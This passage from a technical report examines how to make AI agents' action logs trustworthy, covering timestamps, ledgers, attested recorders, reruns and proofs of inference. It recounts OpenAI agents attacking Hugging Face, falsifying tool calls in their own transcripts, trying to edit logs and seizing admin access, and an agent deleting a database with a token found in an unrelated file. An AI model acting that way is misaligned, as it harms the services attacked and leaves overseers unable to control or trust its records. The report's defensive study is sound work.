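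An ordinary clock reading in each record would have avoided most of this work. If the investigators had distrusted OpenAI's clock, frequent tokens from a TSA would have given outside evidence of the latest time each action could have happened, accurate to about a second. Bitcoin anchors would have been less useful. By OpenAI's timeline, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 on 11 July and used it to obtain internal data at 04:38. Bitcoin block times are too imprecise to separate those events. Ethereum block times are precise enough, but Ethereum anchors would have offered no clear advantage over a TSA.

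A harder problem was that most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset, and some transcripts ended early. To estimate the loss, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

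If the recorder had regularly sent out a digest and a count of the records so far, a verifier would at least have known how many of those records had since disappeared. A TSA's token on the same digest and count would have shown this just as well. Neither method could have restored the missing text or revealed actions that the recorder lost before sending the next digest. For that, OpenAI would have needed a second copy that the resets didn't affect.

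The investigators also had to take OpenAI's word that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction, but they couldn't check the company's systems directly. An anchor would have helped a good deal here. If OpenAI had anchored a Merkle root and record count for each day's transcripts in July, the investigators could have recomputed the roots in August and detected any changes since.

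A TSA's token from July would have settled the matter just as well, unless the investigators suspected the TSA of backdating it for OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, and found evidence against its own agents only on 20 July. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to hide the company's part in the attack would have had no reason to edit the transcripts before then, so daily tokens would have kept the compromise window short enough.

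The same roots could have helped outsiders. According to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, raw records would let researchers reconstruct the attack without relying entirely on a company's account, although OpenAI might have to remove credentials and details of security flaws first. With a Merkle tree of salted records, OpenAI could withhold the dangerous ones and readers could still verify the rest.

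The investigators could not have used an anchor or a token to work out which transcripts they needed. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It later used a simpler, broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to machines that hosted the board. The investigators also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the messages, though they thought it unlikely. Daily digests of the board, lodged outside OpenAI either on a ledger or with a TSA, would have shown whether messages up to 13 July had been altered.

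A ledger would have had one small advantage here. Agents with enough access could have deleted a TSA's tokens if the only copies were on the compromised machines, but they couldn't have deleted an anchor. Sending the tokens to another company every day would have removed that advantage.

Neither method would have helped with the falsified tool calls themselves. If OpenAI had anchored every record within a second, the ledger would now contain valid digests of at least 96 transcripts with false entries.

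Timestamps also couldn't have helped the investigators read the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators found no specific case in which it lied to them, but couldn't be sure that it hadn't. An early search for deception had also missed the falsified tool calls. Caldarelli similarly concludes that AI can help filter out anomalies when checking oracle data, but still depends on the integrity of the data it receives.

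The evidence connecting OpenAI to the attack came from comparing records and didn't involve a ledger. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same account at the outside service. The two companies had separate records of the same events, which is what makes multiple oracles useful.

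### How much assurance a ledger could add

A hypothetical calculation shows how false records limit the value of a better anchor. Let *f* be the share of records that are false at capture and *a* the chance that someone later alters a record without detection. If the two are independent, the share of unreliable records is

1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose that 5 per cent of records are false at capture, and that the risk of later alteration is 0.1 per cent with a TSA and 0.01 per cent with a ledger. The results are:

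TSA: 1 − 0.95 × 0.999 = 5.095%

Ledger: 1 − 0.95 × 0.9999 = 5.010%

The ledger cuts the risk of alteration by 90 per cent, but this reduces the number of unreliable records by only about 85 in every 100,000. The operator could get the same improvement by keeping the TSA and reducing false records at capture from 5 per cent to about 4.91 per cent.

These rates are invented for illustration. The OpenAI transcripts can't provide a real rate per record, because 96 out of 1,300 is the share of transcripts with at least one falsified call, and each transcript contains many records. Any changes the operator makes during the compromise window belong in the 5 per cent, since neither a TSA nor a ledger can detect them.

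Independence here means that true and false records are equally likely to be altered later. If the operator altered only true records, the shares would be 5.1 per cent with a TSA and 5.01 per cent with a ledger. If it altered only records that were already false, both shares would be exactly 5 per cent. The conclusion is the same in either case.

Whether the alterations are concentrated in disputed records matters much more. A dishonest vendor has no reason to rewrite thousands of routine messages, but it may well rewrite the 14:02 entry. Suppose that 1 per cent of records end up in disputes and that all the alterations are among them. At the same overall risk, 10 per cent of the disputed records would be altered if the vendor uses a TSA, and 1 per cent if it uses a ledger. The table compares this with the original example and with a case in which capture is very reliable and the TSA is weak.

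| Hypothetical case | False at capture | Altered later (TSA / ledger) | Unreliable with a TSA | Unreliable with a ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 5% | 0.1% / 0.01% | 5.095% | 5.010% |
| Disputed records only | 5% | 10% / 1% | 14.5% | 5.95% |
| Reliable capture, weak TSA | 0.01% | 5% / 0.5% | 5.010% | 0.510% |

The ledger makes a large difference in the last two rows. Its advantage depends on how likely it is that someone could defeat the TSA, so a customer with good reason to suspect the vendor's TSA should not rely on the average for all records. Roughly, a ledger is the better investment when it cuts the risk of alteration by more percentage points than the same money could cut the risk of false capture. That is most plausible when both sides trust the recorder but not the TSA, whereas in the 14:02 dispute the customer distrusts the recorder too.

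## How to make the record more trustworthy before it is anchored

A better timestamp can't correct a record that was false when the vendor wrote it. A customer who distrusts the vendor's recorder needs evidence from another source. The easiest evidence to get comes from whoever carried out the agent's action, and the hardest to produce is a mathematical proof of the model's calculations.

### Recorders outside the agent's control

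An agent that can edit its own log may do so, as OpenAI's agents tried to. Sharif recommends using a separate gateway to record each tool call, which prevents the agent from editing the log, though the vendor still could.

Emirdag gives custody of the records to an independent organisation. The vendor must submit exactly one record for every "material action", such as transferring money, changing a contract, or altering an outside system in a way that is hard to undo. The database deletion would count. Each record goes through four steps:

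1. The vendor's software writes the record, including hashes of the agent's input and output, and signs it with a key kept in tamper-resistant hardware.
2. The custodian checks the signature, the hash chain and the sequence number. It also checks that the vendor captured the record no more than 300 seconds before submitting it.
3. The custodian adds the record to its log and returns a signed receipt with its own admission time.
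4. A verifier later rechecks the hashes, the signature and the sequence number without needing the vendor's help.

The five-minute limit doesn't stop the vendor from backdating an action. A record contains one time for the action and another for its capture, and the limit applies only to the capture time. At 15:00 the vendor could submit an approval dated 14:02 with a capture time of 14:58, and the custodian would accept it. A verifier should treat a long gap between the two times as suspicious.

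A gap in the sequence numbers reveals a suppressed record only if the event got a number before the record was suppressed. Emirdag also argues that such a gap would reveal suppression even if an attacker controlled the capture software, but the draft lets the custodian assign the numbers on admission, after any suppression has happened.

The main technical drawback is delay. All of an agent's records form one chain, so the software has to finish and sign each record before it can start the next. If the custodian assigns the numbers, the software also has to wait for a reply for every record.

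Emirdag accepts that a vendor and custodian who collude can fabricate or suppress records, and that a verifier who relies on that custodian alone won't notice. If the custodian anchors its latest chain hash to a public ledger every day, the two can't rewrite records from earlier days, but they can still agree on a false record before that day's anchor.

### Receipts from banks, cloud providers and database owners

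The services an agent acts on usually keep their own records. A bank knows which payments it made, a cloud provider knows which requests it received, and a database owner can see whether the data is still there. A receipt signed by one of them is evidence of what the agent actually did, which the vendor's log alone can't provide.

To be useful in a dispute, a receipt should contain the exact request, the account or access token that sent it, the time, the result, and an identifier that matches the receipt to the vendor's log. Emirdag's format has a field for outside references such as payment numbers, but the vendor fills it in, so a verifier still has to see the bank's own record. Another draft on the IETF's site, for records called action capsules, gives all the statements about one decision a shared identifier and puts the outcome in a separate statement. That would make it easier to notice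 an approval with no matching result.

Some records called receipts do not come from a counterparty, so a customer offered "signed receipts" should ask who signs them. The IETF-hosted draft *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) uses the word for a signed record of an action, the party behind it, the policy that applied and the verdict. The draft explicitly does not claim that the recorded inputs were true or that any real-world outcome followed.

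Computing a signature takes almost no time, but it is hard to persuade a bank or cloud provider to issue signed receipts that outsiders can check. Some cloud providers already do something similar for their own logs. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, publishes digests of its log files so that customers can detect changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this requires trusting Amazon, so the digests don't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. PocketOS was in a similar position, since its founder blamed the cloud provider as well as the coding tool.

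The cloud provider never saw the engineer's approval, so for the 14:02 entry the vendor would also need the engineer to sign the approval with a key that only the engineer controls.

A ledger adds little to a dated receipt from a neutral bank, because the verifier can ask the bank for another copy. The customer should ask the bank for receipts directly anyway, since a vendor that passes them on can leave out any that reflect badly on it.

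### Remote attestation

Hardware can offer some assurance even when the vendor runs the recorder. In remote attestation, a processor makes a signed statement about which software it is running. It works like this:

1. As the machine loads each piece of software, the hardware hashes it and combines the result with its previous measurement: *m*(new) = H( *m*(old), digest of the software ). If anyone changes a single program, the final measurement is different.
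2. The verifier sends a random number. The processor returns a quote containing the final measurement, that number and a digest of the recorder's public key, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The random number prevents the vendor from reusing an old quote.
3. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the one for a published build of the recorder. Ideally, an outside expert has read the source code and compiled it to the same measurement.
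4. The recorder signs its log with the private key that matches the public key in the quote. The private key stays in protected memory, so a valid signature ties each record to the published software.

Attestation supports the claim that known software wrote the record, but it doesn't show that the software is free of bugs or that its inputs were true. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls. A verifier could then check that the gateway was running an unmodified build, rather than trust that the vendor hadn't disabled the recorder. They leave this to future work, so they haven't measured its overhead or reliability.

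An attested gateway doesn't help if the agent can bypass it. PocketOS's agent made its deletion with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. A gateway would not have recorded the deletion if the agent had sent the request directly to the cloud provider. To prevent this, the vendor has to keep every working credential inside the gateway, so that the agent can act only through it.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are indirect leaks of secret data. Only certain processors support attestation, and Song notes that the approach doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

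In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on Intel and AMD processors. They attached inexpensive equipment to the server's memory and exposed protected data. In some attacks, they also extracted the keys needed to forge quotes. Intel and AMD responded that the protections were not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

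Hardware attacks are a serious risk if the vendor owns the server, because the customer suspects the vendor, who is also best placed to carry them out. Running the recorder in an independent data centre helps, although the customer then has to trust the data centre's staff.

An anchor can help if someone extracts the recorder's key. With a key extracted in December, they can sign a new version of November's log, but they can't backdate its digest on the ledger to November. They also can't get a token dated November from a trustworthy timestamping authority (TSA).

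### Running the model again

If a customer suspects that the vendor edited the model's output in the log, a verifier who has the model's weights and the full input can run the model again and compare the new output with the logged text.

The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences, because computers round numbers as they go and the order of additions can affect the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The order can change with the type of chip and the number of simultaneous users. Developers can prevent this with special software, but one such approach reduced throughput by about 20 per cent.

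Rerunning a model with the same random seed typically reproduces more than 98 per cent of the tokens. The verifier feeds the recorded text into the model and checks, at each position, whether it would have chosen the same next token. Suppose that honest reruns disagree on 2 per cent of tokens and a cheaper substitute model disagrees on 10 per cent. In 1,000 tokens, the verifier would expect about 20 mismatches from the honest model and 100 from the substitute. If the mismatches are independent, the standard deviations are about 4 and 9, so a limit of 50 mismatches would almost never confuse the two models.

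Counting mismatched tokens makes it much harder to catch a vendor that changes only one word. Replacing "refuse" with "approve" might raise the count from 20 to 21. At each mismatch, the verifier should also check how much more likely the model's own token was than the recorded one, because mismatches in an unaltered record mostly occur where two tokens were almost equally likely. This check would expose a replacement word that was unlikely in context, but would miss a plausible one.

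*TOPLOC* (2025) compares the model's internal numbers instead of its words. Every 32 tokens, the provider stores a compact code for the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. The verifier processes the same text, which is faster than generating it, and checks whether its own values are close enough to the stored ones. It applies separate limits to errors in the exponents and to the mean and median error in the remaining digits.

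In one test, text generated with 32-bit numbers always passed, but text generated with 16-bit numbers passed only when the verifier used the 16-bit model and the limits set for it. The method could therefore expose a provider that promised 32-bit calculations and secretly ran 16-bit ones.

Song observes that such methods need the weights, the unencrypted input and the random seed, which customers of a closed model never have. The model's developer could rerun the model for them. In the 14:02 dispute, this would be reasonable if the developer had no stake in the outcome and the vendor had kept the complete input.

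### Checking a random sample

A verifier can save work by checking only part of the calculation, as long as the provider can't predict which part. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the model's internal values with a Merkle tree. It then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network, with their inclusion proofs. Committing to a whole run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, took 5.8 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes and took 12 milliseconds to check. zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the entire calculation, took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model.

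Song's design uses sampling too, but hides the provider's weights and private prompts. It checks the sampled steps inside a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the bad part is at most

0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

A provider could keep generating new proofs until it got a lucky sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, and the chance of getting one is still at most 2⁻⁴¹. The system takes three sets of samples, 315 in all. In tests on five models, it rejected none of roughly 3.8 million pieces of honestly performed calculation.

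At the default setting, however, the guarantee does not cover a provider that gets just under half of the calculation or just under half of the tokens wrong. Reducing the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Even then, the method is suited to catching a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output, even though one altered token could decide who pays for the database.

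Unlike a TSA, a ledger can be used to choose the samples. The provider can anchor its commitment and then select samples using the digest of a later block. But a customer who is present at the time can supply a random number in place of the digest. With an outside source of randomness and a less demanding error target, Song needs only 153 samples.

### Proofs of the whole calculation

A system that proves the whole calculation leaves no gap for a few altered tokens. This is practical because checking a calculation can be much quicker than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that *C* is the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and columns. Multiplying them again in the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications. A verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and check that

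*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

which takes about 3*n*². For matrices with 4,096 rows, that is nearly 1,400 times less work. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p* and *C* is wrong, the chance of passing is at most 1/*p*. Proofs of inference extend this idea to all the model's layers, and the verifier no longer needs the matrices themselves.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving that a model with published weights produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. It first converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic so that only one answer is correct. The server commits to the weights and every intermediate value, then proves that each step follows from the one before. A hash of the commitments determines the random checks, so the server can't choose convenient ones. The proof also covers the random choice of tokens and the rule for when the reply ends.

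Anthropic has released a prototype called FlashProve. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider can use this type of proof to commit to a model and then show that the model produced each response. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but Sable is not zero-knowledge and would leak closed weights after about 19,000 proofs. In the table, the figures for Sable and FlashProve are Solberg's, and those for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

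| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table isn't a ranking. Still, progress has been fast. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. Sable averages about 44 tokens a second on a model four times as large, though it uses a powerful graphics card.

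Proving still takes far longer than running the model. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times as long with Sable, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95 times as long with FlashProve. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which is cheap for one important decision. But the longest text Solberg tested was 16,384 tokens, and some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts were millions of tokens long.

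A verifier also needs to know how much of the reply a proof covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default setting checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve also can't detect whether a provider has cut a reply short. If the model wrote "delete the volume after making a backup", a log ending at "volume" could pass.

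The vendor can't use Sable to prove what an ordinary model did last month, because Sable's whole-number version sometimes produces different words. An agent would have to run on the whole-number model from the start. That version's most likely next token matched the usual 16-bit model's at 86.3 per cent of positions. On two widely used benchmarks, though, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

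### A proven output can rest on a false input

A proof that a model produced an output doesn't show that the input was true, just as recording data on a ledger doesn't show that the data is true (the oracle problem). Suppose the vendor's server sends the model a message saying that the engineer has approved the deletion, and the model outputs a deletion command. The vendor can prove that the model produced the command, even if the engineer had refused. Song lists the truth of outside tools' answers among the things FlashProve-Next does not protect.

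The proof doesn't show that the command took effect either, because the harness or the cloud provider may have rejected it.

A vendor could also search for a convenient output after the dispute begins. Suppose the model would issue a warning before the deletion in only 5 per cent of runs. If the vendor reruns it 60 times with different random seeds, the chance of getting at least one warning is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

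The vendor can then prove that the model produced that warning. Solberg derives the seed from a number supplied by the client so that the server can't choose it. But when a vendor runs an agent on another company's model, the vendor is the client and so supplies the number. The customer could supply it instead.

An anchor or TSA token from the afternoon of the deletion would rule out a later search, because the vendor would have had to fix the input, seed and output by then. The vendor could still have completed a search before anchoring.

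### Example: an agent pays an invoice

Suppose the same vendor runs an agent that pays a customer's bills. An invoice for $8,400 arrives by email, apparently from a regular supplier but with new bank details. The vendor's log contains an approval from the customer's finance manager at 10:12 and a payment at 10:15. The vendor anchors the log at 10:20. Two weeks later the supplier complains that it hasn't received the money, and the manager denies approving the new account.

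| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's log | The vendor's account of the invoice, the approval and the payment | Whether any of it happened |
| The bank's signed receipt | At 10:15 the bank paid $8,400 to a particular account on an instruction sent with the vendor's credentials | Whether the manager approved it, and whether the account was the supplier's |
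| A log signed by an attested recorder | Known software received the invoice, the approval message and the payment command, and recorded them | Whether the message really came from the manager, and whether the agent did anything outside the recorder |
| The anchor | This version of the log existed by about 10:20 and hasn't changed since | Whether it was true or complete |

The bank's receipt shows whether the payment took place. The customer can also compare the log with the bank's full list of payments to find any the vendor left out. If the vendor replaces the account number in its log with a hash for privacy, as Emirdag's format allows, the customer can hash the number on the bank's receipt and check whether the hashes match. The hash needs a secret salt, which the vendor would have to disclose to the customer.

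A proof of inference could show that the model read the invoice and issued the payment command, but it would be just as valid for a fraudster's invoice as for a genuine one.

The attested recorder would keep the vendor from typing "approved" into the log, but the vendor could still send the recorder a false message in the manager's name. Requiring a signature from the manager's own key would prevent that, unless someone had stolen the key or tricked the manager into using it. Only the receiving bank or the supplier can tell the customer whose account received the money.

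The anchor stops the vendor from adding a 10:12 approval after the supplier's complaint. If the attested recorder works properly, its signature already prevents that, so the anchor matters mainly if somebody later breaks the hardware or steals its key. A timestamping authority's token from 10:20 would give the same protection. The vendor would do better to spend its money first on the manager's signature and the bank's receipt, because they bear directly on the dispute.

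## When keys are stolen or the cryptography ages

The manager's signature and the bank's receipt are only as reliable as the private keys behind them. If a thief copies the manager's key, the thief's approvals will verify exactly as the manager's do. An anchored log relies on several such keys, and the damage depends on which one the thief has.

| Key | What a thief can do with it | What happens if the owner loses it |
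|---|---|---|
| The recorder's signing key | Sign false records that look like the recorder's own | Old signatures still verify, but the recorder needs a new key to sign anything else |
| The key to the account that posts anchors | Post false roots in the vendor's name and spend the account's money | Old anchors stay on the ledger, but the vendor can't add to them from the agreed account |
| The TSA's key | Make tokens with any date, past or present | Old tokens still verify, and the TSA starts using a new key |
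| The keys to encrypted log contents | Read the private contents | Nobody can read those contents, even to defend the vendor |

A thief with the anchoring key can also make an honest vendor look dishonest. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' rule, if one account posts two roots for the same batch number, the first counts and the second is evidence of misbehaviour. If the smart contract accepts any batch number, the thief could cheaply post junk roots for the next 1,000 batches, and each of the vendor's real roots would then arrive second. A Catena log is just as vulnerable, because only the holder of one key can add the next entry. The vendor and customer should agree in advance on a replacement account and how the vendor will announce the change.

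Brömme suggests keeping keys in special hardware, or using threshold signatures, which require several key holders to take part. If signing requires three of five holders, a thief has to compromise three of them. Threshold signatures suit an anchoring account, which may sign only a few times a day.

How much encrypted content a thief can read with a stolen key depends on how the software derives its keys. The Flight Recorder derives all of them from one master secret, so a thief who gets that secret can read every batch, past and future. *Proteus* (2026) describes a logging system for devices that moves to a new key each day, so someone who steals today's key can read today's protected entries but not yesterday's.

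A stolen timestamping authority (TSA) key affects every customer the TSA has served with it, because the thief can write any date into a token. RFC 3161, the timestamping standard by Adams and colleagues, says that nobody can still trust a token signed with a compromised key. It suggests identifying the genuine tokens through the TSA's record of those it issued or through a second token from another TSA. Bitcoin has no single key that would let a thief backdate an anchor, which is an advantage over relying on one TSA.

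### What a break-in spoils

The recorder's key is often on the same machine as the log, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets both. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and stops the intruder from reading earlier entries, or from changing or destroying them without detection. A 1998 version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the limits of any such method. No security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Cryptography also cannot stop the intruder from deleting entries, and can only reveal the deletion once the machine next contacts a trusted one. Preventing deletion takes a physical medium such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

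Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for anchored agent logs. If the vendor anchors its log at 14:20 and an intruder takes over the server at 15:00, the intruder can't change the 14:02 entry undetected. But entries written between 14:20 and 15:00 aren't protected yet, and anything the server writes after 15:00 may be false, however quickly the vendor anchors it.

Schneier and Kelsey recommend that a machine send its log entries elsewhere at least as often as intruders are likely to take it over, even if that is once a minute. A machine with a fast, reliable connection doesn't need their scheme, because it can send each entry to a safe machine as it writes it. Most AI agents run on servers with such a connection, so sending a live copy of the log to another company is often the simplest protection.

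### Keys that the recorder erases

Schneier and Kelsey's method protects earlier entries by changing the key after every entry:

1. Before the log starts, the recorder shares a secret key, A(0), with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry *j*, the recorder uses key A(*j*) to compute a tag, a short code that covers this entry and, through the hash chain, all the earlier ones.
3. The recorder computes the next key, A(*j* + 1) = H( A(*j*) ), and erases A(*j*).

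An intruder who breaks in after entry 60 finds the key A(61). To forge a new tag for entry 41, the engineer's approval, the intruder would need A(41), but nobody can run the hash function backwards to get it from A(61). The trusted machine can start from A(0), compute the later keys and check every tag.

Whoever runs the trusted machine can also forge every tag, so the customer gains nothing if the vendor runs it. Forward-secure signatures avoid this problem. *On the Limits of Consensus under Dynamic Availability and Reconfiguration* (2025) describes the original design, by Bellare and Miner, in which the signer has a single public key and a secret key that changes each period. After each change, the signer deletes the old secret key. Anyone can check the signatures with the public key, and a thief who steals the secret key for 10 November can't sign for 3 November.

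*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) points out that a verifier has to derive every earlier key to check one entry under Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. Checking the last entry in a log of a million takes a million hashes, which is trivial for a laptop but could matter on a small device.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found two weaknesses in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. The first is that an intruder can truncate the log. Someone who breaks in after entry 60 can delete entries 55 to 60, which may show how the break-in happened. The log then ends at entry 54 with a valid tag, as if no later entries had been written.

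The second weakness is delayed detection. Suppose the trusted machine has received entries up to 30. The intruder rewrites entry 41, recalculates the hash chain, and uses the current key to add valid tags to new entries. An auditor with a copy of the log sends the trusted machine only the latest hash and tag, which match, so the log passes. The tag on entry 41 is wrong, but nobody finds out until the trusted machine receives the full log and checks each tag.

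Ma and Tsudik combine each new signature with the earlier ones into a single signature that anyone can verify, then erase the separate signatures. The intruder can't remove the part that covers entries 55 to 60, so a shortened log fails the check. But a failed check doesn't show which entry is wrong. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) notes that earlier work only detects that someone has altered the log, although most entries from before the break-in may be intact. It shows how to recover those entries.

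An anchor that includes a record count also exposes truncation, but only of entries made before the anchor. Forward-secure signing is most useful for entries made after it, in the compromise window, where neither a ledger nor a timestamping authority helps.

Forward-secure signing, in which the signer derives each new key from the last and erases the old one, protects the vendor from intruders but does little for a customer who suspects the vendor. A vendor can keep a copy of its first secret key, derive all the later ones, and re-sign November's log in December. The customer can't verify that the vendor erased anything unless an attested recorder controls the keys. A digest that the vendor gave to an outside party in November still protects the customer better.

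### A theft, a discovery and a revocation

Suppose the recorder has one long-lived signing key and no forward security. On 3 November it signs the 14:02 entry, and the vendor anchors the log at 14:20. An intruder copies the key on 10 November. The vendor discovers the theft on 16 November and revokes the key's certificate on 17 November, which tells verifiers to stop accepting the key. By then, the intruder has signed a false record in which the engineer refuses the deletion.

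| Signed record | Date in the record | Date of anchor | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14:02 approval | 3 November | 3 November | The signature existed a week before the theft, so the intruder didn't make it |
| A genuine routine entry | 11 November | 11 November | Either the recorder or the intruder could have signed it |
| The intruder's forgery | 3 November | 12 November | The signature predates the revocation, but not the theft |
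| A second forgery | 3 November | 20 November | The signature may postdate the revocation, so the verifier should reject it |

Without the anchors, all four signatures would look equally good, because the only dates would be the ones the signers wrote. A cautious verifier would have to reject them all, including the genuine approval. A timestamp lets the verifier accept the approval by proving that its signature existed before the revocation. A TSA's token from 3 November would prove this just as well as an anchor would.

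But the forgery from 12 November also predates the revocation, so a verifier who checks only the revocation date will accept it. The cutoff should be the last time the key was known to be safe, and revocation lists have an optional field for the date of the suspected compromise. If investigators can only say that the key was safe on 8 November, everything signed with it from 9 November onwards is in doubt, including honest entries.

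The ledger accepts the forgery's digest like any other, because its nodes have no record of the recorder's key or of the vendor revoking it. The forgery's anchor stays on the ledger permanently, with an accurate block time. The vendor could anchor a notice of the theft, but a verifier would have to know where to look for it.

Forward-secure signatures with a new key each day would have prevented both forgeries, because the intruder couldn't have signed records dated 3 November. The intruder could still have signed false records dated 10 November or later.

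The vendor could also falsely claim a theft. If the 14:02 entry hurt its case, it might say that someone stole the key on 2 November. The contract can discourage this by making each side responsible for anything signed with its key until it reports the key stolen. The same rule should apply to the engineer's key.

### Three real failures

In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July created a certificate that could impersonate Google's websites. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. Somebody used that certificate to spy on the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, before it was discovered at the end of August. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it was bankrupt by 20 September.

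Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that DigiNotar had generally kept its log files on the servers the intruder controlled, and that someone had tampered with them. The investigators therefore couldn't rule out other false certificates. Digests stored outside the company would have exposed changes to entries from before the break-in, but could not have made the later entries trustworthy.

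On 3 May 2020, DigiCert, an American certificate authority, announced that intruders had gained access to the signing key of its CT2 transparency log the previous evening, through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. DigiCert thought the intruders hadn't realised that they had the key, but it called any later timestamp from the log suspect and asked browsers to remove the log from their trusted lists. A timestamp's date could no longer prove that it was genuine, since anyone with the key could have backdated it. The damage was limited because browsers required timestamps from more than one log, so a thief with only this key could not have made them accept a certificate that was missing from the public logs. A vendor can protect its own log in the same way by using several timestamping authorities (TSAs).

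In August 2025 Nikon began issuing certificates for its Z6III camera so that it could sign photographs as authentic. In September a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera would also sign pictures it hadn't taken, without anyone stealing a key. Its multiple-exposure mode combines a stored image with a new one, and the camera signed the result even if the stored image came from a device with no authentication. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

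The owner of a stolen key can fix the problem by replacing the key and securing the new one. But replacing the key alone would not have stopped the Nikon camera from signing false pictures, so its software needed correcting. The intruder at DigiNotar also used the company's own signing system to make certificates, and hardware that prevents keys from being copied does not prevent this. Similarly, an AI agent that can feed false messages to its recorder can get them signed without stealing the recorder's key.

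### Renewing a timestamp

A signature can also lose its value if someone discovers how to work out private keys from public ones. Anyone with the method could then forge a perfect TSA token dated 3 November 2026. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) calls one version of this threat "harvest now, forge later", in which an attacker copies public evidence today and waits until forging signatures becomes possible. Honest vendors would suffer too, because auditors could no longer tell their tokens from forgeries.

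Quantum computers are the best-known threat to today's signatures. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) describes how NIST, the US standards institute, plans to replace the vulnerable algorithms. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the basis of most current signatures, after 2030, and *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it will disallow them under its standards after 2035. A vendor that keeps its logs for ten years will still need its November 2026 token after both dates.

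RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, sets out how to renew a timestamp. For the 14:02 log, it could work like this:

1. In 2029, while RSA signatures are still secure, the vendor hashes its old token and sends the digest to a TSA that uses a newer type of signature.
2. The TSA returns a new token dated 2029. The vendor keeps both tokens, along with the certificates and revocation lists needed to check the old one.
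3. In 2036 a verifier first checks the new token, which shows that the old one existed in 2029. Nobody could forge RSA signatures then, so the old token is genuine and the log existed in November 2026.

One renewal can cover many tokens. Ten years of daily tokens come to about 3,650, and the vendor can put them all under one Merkle root. Each old token then needs an inclusion proof of only 12 digests.

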